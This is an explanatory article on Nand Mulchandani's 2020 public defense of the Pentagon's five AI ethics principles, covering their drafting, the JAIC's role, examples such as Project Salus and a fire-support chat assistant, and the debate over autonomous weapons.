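# Nand Mulchandani's public defense of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

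## The five principles and Mulchandani's role

Nand Mulchandani is a software entrepreneur and former government technology official who in 2020 became one of the main public spokesmen for the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The department (DoD), now also called the Department of War, adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. They commit it to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Mulchandani was then chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a Pentagon office set up to speed the military's adoption of AI. DoD made JAIC the focal point for carrying out the principles. Mulchandani ran the office as acting director from June to the end of September 2020. He explained and defended the principles in public but did not write or adopt them.

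### How the principles came about

DoD had promised in its 2018 AI strategy to set out principles for the lawful and ethical use of AI. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy, also provided for a senior official to coordinate the department's AI work. This was the director of the JAIC, whose legal duties included working with others on "ethical, legal and other policies" for the use of AI in operations. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, drafted the principles. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

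The board made its recommendation in October 2019. Its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, describes a 12-month process with two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI specialists, two practical exercises with DoD leaders and staff, and 13 meetings of an informal working group that included representatives of partner countries. The board also took written comments from the public and interviewed dozens of people, including ethicists, lawyers, human rights experts and venture capitalists. DoD says the consultation took 15 months. The two counts probably start at different points, since the board's 12 months begin after the department first assigned the study.

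In 2019 the board argued for acting partly because of rivals, since few norms existed for military AI and near-term choices could decide whether those norms became democratic or authoritarian. It also argued that principles would build trust in AI, both inside the department and among the public, and it wanted to repair DoD's ties with universities and companies, which it believed had weakened over thirty years. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, had made that problem plain in 2018. The board had therefore raised both rivals and industry before Mulchandani took them up in 2020.

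Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, accepted the recommendation and directed Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, to formally adopt the five principles. Deasy announced the decision at a Pentagon press conference, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said on the center's behalf that the decision set the United States and its allies apart from adversaries.

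The Department of Defense's official notice of that day, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, presents the principles as additions to rules that already bound the armed forces: the Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the body of federal law on the military), the law of war and existing treaties. Those rules apply whatever the technology, but DoD added to them because, it said, AI raises "new ethical ambiguities and risks". The principles cover both combat and non-combat functions. NDTV's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence in War* gives examples ranging from intelligence-gathering and surveillance to predicting maintenance problems in planes or ships.

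### What each principle requires

Each principle is a single sentence in the adopted text.

- Responsible: DoD personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The sentence contains no measure of what level is appropriate for which system, and it does not name anyone to decide.
- Equitable: the department must take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Minimizing allows some bias to remain, and the text sets no amount that would be too much. "Unintended" matters as well, because some military systems have to treat people differently by design, for example by telling a combatant from a civilian.
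- Traceable: "relevant personnel" must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, of how DoD developed it and of how it operates. Methods, data sources, design procedure and documentation must be open to audit. How much a test engineer needs to understand, and how much an operator in the field, is again a matter of judgment.
- Reliable: every AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service. This is the easiest of the five to check, since a program office either has written down what a system is for or has not. The text sets no pass mark for the tests, however, and they need not cover any use outside the defined ones.
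- Governable: DoD must design systems that do their intended job, that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and that include a means of disengaging or deactivating them if they behave in unintended ways.

There is a reasonable case for loose wording, because the same principles have to cover a program that forecasts engine repairs and one that helps commanders in combat. A fixed level of human judgment would be excessive for the first or inadequate for the second. The Defense Innovation Board said that its draft principles would apply differently to different uses, and that one might override another in some contexts. But loose wording also lets two officials read "appropriate" quite differently and both claim to comply, and the text gives outsiders little basis for proving either wrong. NDTV reported that the principles fell short of the stronger restrictions arms control advocates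 wanted.

None of the five principles requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act or approve before a system's output takes effect. "Responsible" comes closest, but it does not specify how much human judgment is needed. "Governable" concerns the power to switch off a system that has started to misbehave, which is weaker control than approval in advance.

### What changed between the draft and the adopted text

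DoD kept the board's five headings but reworded every sentence beneath them. The most general change was replacing "should" with "will", which turned advice into commitments.

| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
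| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
| Traceable | Understanding by "technical experts" | Understanding by "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Tests of "safety, security, and robustness" | Tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" after "unintended behavior" |

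The edit to "equitable" weakened the principle in one respect and broadened it in another. Because "minimize" replaced "avoid", a department that has reduced bias without removing it has met the adopted standard but might have missed the board's. The difference is limited, since both versions require only "deliberate steps" and neither guarantees a result. The adopted sentence also covers unintended bias of any kind, whereas the board was concerned with bias that would harm people. The draft's mention of combat and non-combat systems was dropped from this sentence, but the principle still covers both because the notice applies all five principles to them.

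The adopted version of the "governable" principle is broader and less specific than the board's. The board wanted systems able to avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and DoD changed this to unintended "consequences". DoD also dropped the phrase "human or automated", leaving open whether a person or a piece of software switches a system off. Finally, it removed "escalatory", the one kind of misbehavior the board had named, which refers to behavior that risks making a conflict wider or more violent. An escalating system still counts as showing unintended behavior under the adopted text, so the duty to be able to stop it survives, but designers and testers lose the signal to look for escalation in particular.

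DoD's removal of "outcomes" from the "responsible" principle may matter as much as either of these changes. A person can be responsible for using a system properly and still deny responsibility for the outcome, and the board's wording left less room for that defense. DoD did not explain any of the edits in its notice, so one can only guess why it made them.

### The JAIC and the older rule on weapons

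The JAIC was still young when it took on the principles. According to a timeline from the JAIC (2020), it was established in June 2018, was assigned a director in January 2019, was fully funded in March 2019 and made its first deliveries that summer. Under the adoption notice, it became "the focal point for coordinating implementation" of the principles across the department. It was already leading working groups that gathered advice from the armed services and from AI experts within DoD. By May 2020 it was also trying out ethics terms in a contract.

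The JAIC's coordinating role was modest. The notice does not give it power to stop another office's program for breaching a principle, or set any deadline, reporting duty or penalty. The JAIC's main job was to get AI into use faster, so it had to promote the technology while also looking after the rules for it. Its spokesmen represented it in both roles.

DoD already had a separate policy for weapons. Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The Federation of American Scientists, summarizing the directive when it came out, said it was meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive requires certain autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials, but it does not ban them.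 According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo that review. NDTV therefore overstates the policy when it describes the directive as requiring humans to be in control of automated weapons.

The directive and the five principles overlap only partly. The Defense Innovation Board distinguished AI from autonomy, pointing out that some autonomous systems contain no AI and that most military AI will probably have nothing to do with lethal force. Only the principles cover an AI maintenance forecast, only the directive covers an autonomous weapon without AI, and both cover an AI-driven autonomous weapon.

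The 2012 version of the directive was in force when Mulchandani spoke. The Department of Defense replaced it on 25 January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and called for annual reviews after that. Ruben Gallego, a member of Congress, warned that an update that cut safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

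### Mulchandani's career and his public appearances

Mulchandani came to the Pentagon from the software business. He studied computer science and mathematics at Cornell, and later earned degrees in management at Stanford and public administration at Harvard. According to the Hoover Institution, he began his career working on compilers at Sun Microsystems. He went on to co-found and lead several companies, including Oblix (bought by Oracle), Determina (bought by VMware) and ScaleXtreme (bought by Citrix). His last private-sector job before he joined the government was as a vice president at Citrix, Defense Daily reported.

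Mulchandani joined the JAIC in 2019 as its first chief technology officer, after more than 25 years in Silicon Valley, according to the JAIC (2022). Shanahan handed over the center to him on 1 June 2020, until a three-star officer could be confirmed as permanent director. In C4ISRNET's *Interim director takes over Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, Shanahan praised him for bringing the "lens of a software company CEO" to the work. The 2019 law made the JAIC's director responsible for developing ethics policy, so Mulchandani presumably took on that responsibility during his four months as interim director.

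Marine Corps Lieutenant General Michael Groen then took over as director. Mulchandani returned as chief technology officer on 1 October 2020, the day he gave the interview in National Defense Magazine's *Q&A with Joint AI Center Chief Technology Officer* (2020). He stayed in that post until March 2022.

The CIA named him its first chief technology officer in April 2022. He took the oath that June and left exactly three years later, on 21 June 2025, but stayed on as an adviser (FedScoop, *Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA*, 2025). The Hoover Institution then appointed him a visiting fellow for 2025–26, and the speaker page for HumanX, a conference held in April 2026, still listed him under that title. He also has a commercial interest in the field, having joined the board of a defense software company in September 2025 (Second Front Systems, 2025).

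Mulchandani often spoke about the principles after their adoption, but he was not closely involved in making them. The board drafted them, Esper adopted them, and Deasy and Shanahan presented them. In the adoption notice, Schmidt credits Deasy and Shanahan as champions of the effort, and Mulchandani's name does not appear. His statements are good evidence of how the JAIC's leadership wanted people to understand the principles in 2020, but weaker evidence of what the drafters meant by a given word.

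He spoke about the principles on four main public occasions that year, twice as chief technology officer and twice as acting director:

- 27 May: an online event hosted by GovExec, a publisher for government readers, which MeriTalk covered. He was still chief technology officer, five days short of taking over the center.
- 8 July: a briefing for reporters at the Pentagon, his first press conference there, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains 'Overwhelming Support' From Tech Firms* (2020).
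- 10 September: an on-camera, on-the-record briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room. Photographs published by DVIDS (2020), the military's media service, show him with Army Colonel Brad Boyd, the JAIC's chief of joint warfighting operations, and Jane Pinelis, its chief of testing and evaluation.
- 15 October: the Politico AI Summit, two weeks after his return to the post of chief technology officer. Rivers (2020), in *JAIC's Nand Mulchandani on Global AI Partnerships, Ethical Framework Dev't*, summarized his remarks.

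## The claim that ethics and fast fielding are compatible

The JAIC has two tasks, speeding up military AI and looking after the rules for it, and there are two ways to argue that they are compatible. The weaker claim is that ethics rules need not delay fielding, which means getting a system into military users' hands. The stronger claim is that ethics rules speed up adoption, because people use only systems they trust.

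The stronger claim, that the rules help adoption, can be true even if the weaker claim, that they don't delay fielding, is false. For example, a review might delay a system by three months but lead users to trust it enough that twice as many units adopt it.

### Who made the claim

Press and official news accounts of Mulchandani's briefings on 8 July and 10 September 2020, and his published interviews from that year, do not quote him making either claim. This section therefore reconstructs his position from remarks he made on separate occasions and may never have combined in this way.

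He came close in July 2020, when 15 JAIC staff finished a nine-week ethics course called the Responsible AI Champions pilot. In an announcement by the JAIC (2020), he called this "an inflection point for the JAIC and DoD AI adoption", but he did not explain how the training would help adoption. He mentioned speed and ethics together again on 10 September. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020) reports that the JAIC wanted to get AI to front-line troops as soon as possible, and that Mulchandani wanted confidence that the systems would work and follow ethical guidelines. However, an official who wants both may still have to trade some of one for the other.

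Mulchandani's colleagues were more explicit. In FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*, Alka Patel, the JAIC's head of AI ethics policy, made the weaker claim in September 2020 that "ethics is not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down." She was describing an intention, and she conceded that ethics might look like an obstacle if rivals put fewer constraints on their own military AI.

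Michael Groen, by then the JAIC's director, made the stronger claim in March 2021. According to Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race*, he rejected suggestions that the ethics guidelines were slowing AI down, and argued that commanders would not use systems they did not trust. He said trust came from "an ethical baseline" and from testing that showed a system working where the military would deploy it. At most, this shows that commanders must trust AI before they will use it. It doesn't show whether ethics rules add much trust beyond what good test results would produce alone.

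### Mulchandani's argument

Mulchandani's argument starts with the consequences of mistakes. On 27 May 2020, according to MeriTalk, he said that when Netflix's AI recommends a poor film, the result is "basically a bad movie night", and that DoD could not risk one. A streaming company can release a mediocre recommendation system and improve it as people use it, but a military command has much less room to do that with software that helps it direct artillery. This is a good reason to have safeguards, even slow ones, so it doesn't show that safeguards are compatible with fast fielding. The argument also needs the premise that failures themselves cause delays, for instance because a command withdraws a faulty system and then refuses the next one. Mulchandani did not make that premise explicit.

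He came nearest to the stronger claim on 15 October, at the Politico AI Summit, where he described explainability (the ability to tell why a system produced a given output), testing, trust and ethics as "highly connected". According to MeriTalk, he also said that one reason AI had not spread further was that people needed to trust the government to use it ethically. In the same remarks, he gave a second reason, that AI was still "brittle and very early-stage technology". A statement of principles would not make AI less brittle, though better testing might.

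Groen was talking about a commander's trust that a system will work, whereas Mulchandani, in MeriTalk's account, meant trust in the government's conduct. Published principles may reassure voters or software engineers but do little for a commander, who will probably care more about how the system performed in trials.

The argument about training data is stronger. Lopez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Requires Diverse Image Data*, reports a conference panel on 17 July at which Mulchandani discussed systems that DoD deploys around the world. He warned that their training data may not represent the world's terrain or the variety of human faces. More varied data would reduce unintended bias, as the "equitable" principle requires, and also make the systems less likely to fail in a new place.

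Collecting and checking that data still takes time, and the two goals do not always coincide. A system that DoD builds for only one region can perform well there without worldwide data. Sometimes the data barely exists. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, told Defense One that an adversary might have only one or two of the launchers a system is supposed to recognize. Rodriguez also said that bias can break algorithms and lead users to abandon them. Mulchandani's version of the fairness argument does not make this connection to adoption.

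Mulchandani's last premise is that the JAIC would field decision support before autonomy. In a May 2020 interview with VentureBeat, he said that the biggest short-term change from AI would come in decision support, meaning software that sorts, predicts or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. He called it "easily deployable" without the ethical and other issues that the JAIC was grappling with for the longer term. On 1 October he told National Defense that the JAIC would begin with decision support and with people and machines working in teams, and then "work our way towards things like autonomy". He explained in October that commanders need time and training to absorb new technology, and did not mention ethics as a reason for the order.

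Starting with easy cases is sensible, but it postpones the conflict between ethics and speed and doesn't show that the two are compatible. "Decision support" also covers systems with very different risks, including a forecast of mask shortages and the JAIC's software for sorting requests for artillery and air support, which Breaking Defense described in July. Mulchandani told VentureBeat that AI was powerful because it could produce "non-obvious" results that people would not think of, but those results are the hardest for a user to check. An officer who accepts a surprising recommendation without understanding it formally makes the decision, but the software has most of the influence over it.

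### Project Salus

The JAIC's best example of fast work with ethics and legal staff involved was Project Salus, a tool for forecasting supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The center launched it in March 2020, according to GovCIO Media's *JAIC is Using Data to Predict Supply Chain Shortages Caused by COVID-19*. The National Guard and Northern Command, which oversees US military operations in North America, used the tool. The team combined data from government, retailers and other companies, and used about 40 models to predict where critical supplies would run short. The tool initially tracked masks, ventilators and other medical supplies, according to ExecutiveGov's *JAIC Unveils AI-Based Supply Chain Forecast Tech*. VentureBeat's *The Pentagon's AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition, and China* also mentions forecasts for water and hotel rooms.

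The JAIC asked for the basic requirements and showed its users a first version after seven or eight days, instead of spending a year on specifications. Mulchandani told VentureBeat that the users were puzzled by how "half-baked" it seemed, and he described it as "a bare bones product that barely works". The team then revised it with the users, and the product went from idea to working prototype in two months. Product managers, legal and policy staff, testers and the people who dealt with military customers worked together from the start. Mulchandani also told VentureBeat that the JAIC's testers made sure products followed "many of the ethical principles", but he did not say which ones they left out.

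Doing legal and ethical work alongside engineering from the start supports the weaker claim. A lawyer who joins a project at the start can object to a data source before engineers have built dozens of models on it. If the lawyer sees only the finished product, the engineers may have to rebuild much of it. Doing the work in parallel also need not add to the total time.

Salus is weak evidence that this happened, though. There was no similar project without lawyers and testers to compare it with, and the published accounts do not describe any changes those staff requested. The review may have been quick because the JAIC organized it well, or because there was little to review. The pandemic also gave everyone a reason to hurry and made users want the product badly, so it is hard to tell from Salus whether ethics increased demand.

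It was also an unusually easy case. The tool forecast shortages, and people decided what to send where. Nobody had to ask whether it would help select a target or how an enemy might deceive it. Its errors could still have mattered, since someone might have died if a ventilator went to the wrong city. Bias was possible too, because data from retailers could underrepresent places with few large stores. Defense Daily's *DoD’s Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For ‘JAIC 2.0’* reported in July that Mulchandani wanted to apply lessons from lower-risk projects to battlefield AI. The method of bringing everyone in early may well carry over, but there is much less reason to expect that the two-month schedule will.

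Accounts differ on whether the JAIC had fielded Salus by the spring. FedScoop reported in April that Northern Command and the National Guard were using its dashboard, and ExecutiveGov said it had been fielded to their information systems. In May, however, the JAIC called it a "predictive dashboard prototype tool". Defense One's *Pentagon looks to expand JAIC's supply chain pilot* (2020) reported that users had tested it, that the team was on its second round of short development cycles, and that the JAIC was preparing to transition it. Probably all of these accounts are accurate, and military users had a prototype while the JAIC was still developing it. In September, the Department of Defense reported that Northern Command was using JAIC products to predict supply problems, so some of this work seems to have lasted. But two months was the time it took to produce a usable prototype, and the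 accounts do not establish how long a finished and fully tested version took, or whether there was one.

Another JAIC product is better evidence about fielding. Mulchandani told National Defense in October 2020 that a model for predicting helicopter engine failures was "fully operational and in the field" with Special Operations Command and had correctly identified engines with failing parts. The model has a real safety benefit, but it is another maintenance tool, and he did not say how long the ethics or testing work had taken.

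### Where ethics work takes time

Mulchandani said on 27 May that "code and technology generally gets ahead of where things really should be", MeriTalk reported. He was explaining why the JAIC had begun to put ethics terms into a request for proposals (RFP), the document that sets out a contract's requirements for bidders. The remark is consistent with the weaker claim if early attention to ethics lets the rules keep up with the code. But he was also conceding that fast development tends to get ahead of ethics without that attention. He mentioned a "huge internal debate" over how to apply the principles in code, so the JAIC had not found this part easy.

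In August 2020, Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, described one source of the difficulty in Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020): ethical requirements are "very qualitative", and her staff had to translate them into something measurable for each product. A measure of bias in a supply forecast, for instance, would be little use for software that reads sensor images. The JAIC tried to limit the delay by collecting ethical requirements at the beginning, together with security and user requirements, and by sending test results back to developers as they worked. That should catch some problems while they are easy to fix, but the JAIC still had to write the measures and run the tests.

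FedScoop reported in September 2020 that competition with foreign adversaries created a tension at the JAIC between moving fast and testing thoroughly. This was the reporter's judgment, but officials' statements in the same article support it. Pinelis said that few JAIC programs were mature enough to have gone through every type of testing, which included trials with operators and checks on how people and the system worked together. Mulchandani said that much AI testing was still manual and that there were not enough tools for it.

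Mulchandani's measure of success also has a problem. He told National Defense that on the technology side the JAIC judged itself by customer adoption, and that Silicon Valley praises organizations that deliver products. Adoption is evidence of trust if users are free to refuse, but a military unit may use a tool because a superior expects it to. Counting adopted products also leaves out any bad ones the JAIC stopped. However, Mulchandani also counted policy work as something the JAIC delivered, and he cited a meeting of 13 or more countries on AI policy and ethics among its successes.

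A defender of the compatibility claim could reply that testing saves time overall, because a failure in service would delay a program more than a few extra months of trials would. This is plausible for systems whose failures are dangerous. But a defender who argues this way accepts a delay now to avoid a longer one later, and so gives up the weaker claim for those systems and relies on the stronger one. To show that the stronger claim is true, DoD would need to compare how widely units used similar tools that had received different amounts of ethics work. Neither Mulchandani nor Groen offered such a comparison.

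### Later statements on speed and safeguards

Mulchandani's later remarks complicate his 2020 explanation for slow adoption. In late 2021, in Army Sustainment's *Sustainment Transformation*, he called access to usable data "the biggest hurdle" to using AI in logistics. For the engine work, his team first had to download the data from hard drives. He did not mention ethics in that interview. If poor data was the main obstacle, greater trust would have done little to speed adoption. But a project that spends months cleaning data has time to do its ethics work in parallel. Some of the work is the same, since Patel's office was recording where the JAIC's data came from and what it was for.

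According to the JAIC, when Mulchandani left in March 2022, he named policy, acquisition and community building as ways it had helped "deploy and scale AI". An Associated Press interview published by Fortune in May 2024 describes "considerable urgency" in his later work at the CIA, because adversaries were already spreading AI-generated fakes. By then, thousands of US intelligence analysts were using a text-generating AI system that he oversaw. He nevertheless compared AI to a crazy, drunk friend, which suggests he thought people should check its answers.

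DoD's leaders have since moved toward treating speed and safeguards as competing goals. Shinego's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* reports that in April 2025 Bianca Herlory, the Joint Staff's AI lead, still presented early experimentation and training as essential to responsible use. The tone changed in January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later.

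In his AI memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how well an AI system's behavior matches what its users intend. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "barriers" that the department would now treat as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He may have meant slow procedures more than testing itself. Even so, he accepted a trade-off between speed and safeguards that Groen had denied in 2021.

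Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the new policy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI rather than by whether the AI is reliable. Mulchandani had also measured success by adoption, but he wanted more testing tools and linked testing and ethics to trust. If Groen was right that commanders won't use AI they distrust, cutting back on testing should eventually leave the department with systems that few commanders rely on. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the JAIC in 2022. Those figures could look good even if commanders were ignoring the systems, unless the office also measures how much the systems are used.

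## Weapons, rival powers and the trust of technology companies

By the summer of 2020 the JAIC was shifting its focus from maintenance and disaster relief to combat. Mulchandani told reporters on 8 July that it was spending more that year on joint warfighting, or tools to help the armed services fight together, than on all its other mission areas combined. Reporters asked whether that included lethal AI.

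### What he said about lethal AI

A reporter reminded Mulchandani that Shanahan, shortly before retiring, had said the military was about to field-test its first "lethal" AI. According to Breaking Defense, Mulchandani replied that many of the JAIC's products "will go into weapons systems" but that "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapons systems." He said a joint warfighting product was about to enter testing and would have "operators, human in the loop, human control". He described it as "tactical edge AI", roughly software for use close to the fighting, but did not name it, C4ISRNET reported.

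Part of the confusion came from the word "lethal", which the Pentagon often applies to anything that makes forces more effective in combat. Mulchandani called the killer robot "such an outer edge case" and said the military was "nowhere near it" in hardware, software or algorithms, according to VentureBeat. But he saw "huge potential for using AI in offensive capabilities" in cyber operations, though he declined to give examples.

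On 10 September he made a broader claim, quoted in Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's JAIC Says It's Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits*: "There's no lethal autonomous weapon systems being deployed or fielded". He added that the JAIC was researching autonomy and that there was "no question" autonomous capabilities should enter real operations. These statements are compatible, because a vehicle can steer itself or a camera can follow a truck without any software deciding to shoot.

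The difference between an autonomous weapon and other military AI can be small, however. At the same briefing, Colonel Boyd described Agile Condor, a pod that would let the MQ-9 Reaper drone keep watching its targets after losing contact with its ground station. The Reaper can also carry missiles. If software is already finding and tracking the target, the main thing keeping the aircraft from being an autonomous weapon is a design or rule that stops it from firing until a person is back in contact.

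Mulchandani's July assurance also covered only the JAIC's own products. Groen said in June 2021 that the armed services developed or led most AI for specific weapons, Defense Daily reported. The September statement appears to cover the whole department, including programs Mulchandani did not run. It is consistent with the Defense Innovation Board's finding that the United States built lethal autonomous weapons in the 1980s but no longer had any in its inventory. The statement was also unusually direct. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the US military was deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct denial from DoD.

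### The fire support assistant

Mulchandani's best example of a human in the loop was software for handling requests for artillery and air support, which the JAIC was developing with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Army office that buys tactical communications equipment. He said a targeting officer has "literally 10 to 15 different chat windows all moving at the same time". The software used natural language processing, a branch of AI, to condense those messages, put them in order and highlight the most important, but an officer still made the decision.

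Suppose a platoon asks for artillery fire on a farmhouse, and two minutes later another unit reports in a different window that families are sheltering there. The software puts the request at the top of the list but leaves the report out of its summary. The officer checks the coordinates, sees no problem and approves the strike, so a person is in the loop but never sees the report that would have changed the decision.

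Human approval is a good safeguard against errors the officer can see, such as a target inside a marked no-strike zone, but it does little against omissions. Misranking a message is less serious if it stays on the screen, but the officer may still read it too late. A unit under fire could go without support because its call for help was ranked too low.

The "responsible" principle covers the people who develop and deploy the system as well as the officer who uses it. In the farmhouse case, much of the responsibility should probably fall on whoever decided how short the summaries would be and how much the software could leave out. The principle allows for that, but it doesn't specify how an investigator should divide the blame.

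The "equitable" principle, which concerns bias, applies to a chat tool too. A model trained mostly on US Army messages might give a lower rank to messages that use Marine jargon or that an allied soldier wrote in English as a second language. Testers could check for this by comparing how often the software drops urgent messages from different kinds of sender.

The most useful feature for the "traceable" principle would be a link from every line of the summary to the original message, and a record of what the software left out. This is technically feasible. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning* describes a later tool that Lincoln Laboratory was developing for an Air Force operations center, which retrieves and cites specific information from chat conversations. Mulchandani did not say in the published accounts whether the JAIC's assistant had such links. They help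 an officer who doubts a summary, and an investigator afterwards, but an officer with no reason for doubt may never click on one.

The "reliable" principle calls for AI to have a defined use and to be tested within that use. Average accuracy would be a poor test of the chat software, because most messages probably don't matter much. A better test would count the critical messages it misses. If 1,000 critical messages passed through the software in a week and it caught 99.5% of them, it would miss five. That number should be compared with the misses of an officer watching 15 windows unaided, who will also miss some. If the officer misses 20, the software makes the command post safer. The press accounts of the two briefings give no error rate for the software or for an unaided officer.

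Under the "governable" principle, the officer must be able to turn the assistant off and go back to the raw chat. An off switch is easy to build, but it works only if the command post still has enough people practiced at reading all the chat windows. Someone also has to notice the fault, which is harder with a missing message than with a crash because a missing message looks the same as one nobody sent. The principle asks for systems that can detect unintended consequences, so the JAIC could have met it more fully by having a second program or a person check samples of the discarded messages.

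### His assurances and the written rules

Mulchandani was describing what the JAIC was building in 2020, which went beyond what the rules required. Neither the five principles nor Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Nextgov describes this as an appropriate level of human "control", a stronger word than the directive uses. Just Security points out that an operator can meet the standard without being in constant control of a weapon. It also reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment varies with the circumstances.

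So Mulchandani's description of current products included more human control than the rules required. If the JAIC had later removed the human operator from its flagship product, the product would no longer have matched what he told reporters, but the change would not necessarily have broken any rule. A weapon that then selected and engaged targets by itself might have needed a senior review, and could have passed it. Mulchandani was careful to say "right now", and he cited the directive openly, but a reader of the July coverage could easily have mistaken his description of the product for a policy.

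The directive would also have been little help with the fire support assistant, because it governs weapon systems and the assistant only sorts messages. Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, said in September that the center had people ready to raise the alarm "should we start approaching 3000.09". That safeguard makes sense for a drone that is gradually gaining functions, but software that shapes what an officer knows could influence many strikes without coming close to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

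### The critics' case and the DoD's reply

Human Rights Watch, which helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, wanted a rule that did not depend on what the Pentagon was building. Its *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and describes meaningful human control over force as "an ethical imperative, a legal necessity, and a moral obligation". Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would also require states to maintain such control over the use of all other autonomous weapons.

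In September 2020, the United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020) told the UN talks on conventional weapons that discussion should stay "grounded in reality rather than speculative scenarios", and that what the law of war requires often depends on how a force uses a weapon. Mulchandani's "outer edge case" was a more casual version of the same reply. The reply has some merit. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile needs a different arrangement from an officer planning a strike for the next day, and "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition.

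His claim that the technology was nowhere near is harder to defend. It is fair if he meant the Terminator. But Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts for enemy radars and attacks them, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has since described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. The critics were right that the question was not speculative, though this does not settle whether a ban is the best answer. A ban on autonomous weapons would also do little about the farmhouse case, unless "meaningful" control required the person in control to be properly informed.

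### China, Russia and the allies

Mulchandani often explained American restraint by contrasting the United States with China. In July he conceded that China led in some areas, naming "unregulated facial recognition for universal surveillance" and text analysis for censorship, but said that the United States chose not to build such systems. His reason, which Martin (2020) quotes in *JAIC Director Nand Mulchandani*, was that "our constitution and privacy laws protect the rights of U.S. citizens". He also said that the JAIC was not testing any form of facial recognition. His reason reasonably explains why the Pentagon does not watch Americans as the Chinese state watches its citizens. It explains much less about the treatment of foreigners, whom the US military mostly watches and whom he did not mention in that remark.

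In September he also criticized weapons exports, saying that China and Russia were exporting autonomous weapons "without policies and controls in place", which he called "incredibly dangerous". There was some evidence for this in China's case. The Congressional Research Service (2020) recorded Esper's statement that the Chinese company Ziyan had advertised a fully autonomous helicopter drone, the Blowfish A3, which it had reportedly exported to the Middle East. A manufacturer's advertisement, however, is weak proof of what a drone can do. Brookings' *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation* (2020) warned that such technology could spread to non-state groups and to armies with little regard for the law of war. In the published accounts, Mulchandani gave no Russian example and no details of either country's export rules. The Congressional Research Service also noted that Israel, an American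 partner, had exported the Harpy to five countries, including China.

Mulchandani asserted that the United States led the world in the military uses of AI that mattered most, and the evidence he offered was the JAIC's own work.

Mulchandani proposed working with allies. The JAIC hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense on 15 and 16 September 2020, with military and defense representatives from 13 nations, and said the two days focused on ethical principles and how to build them into AI development. Rivers reported that in October Mulchandani called global partnerships key to using global datasets. He had already warned that systems trained on too narrow a range of terrain and faces might fail abroad, and allies have data that the United States lacks.

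He did not explain how ethics and data were connected. His argument was probably that a government with strict privacy laws will share data more readily with a partner that follows similar rules, which is plausible. Allies were willing to discuss ethics at the meeting, and Esper had announced that the partners would work on frameworks for sharing data. But neither fact shows that they shared any data, or that common principles were the reason if they did.

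### Google, Project Maven and "overwhelming support"

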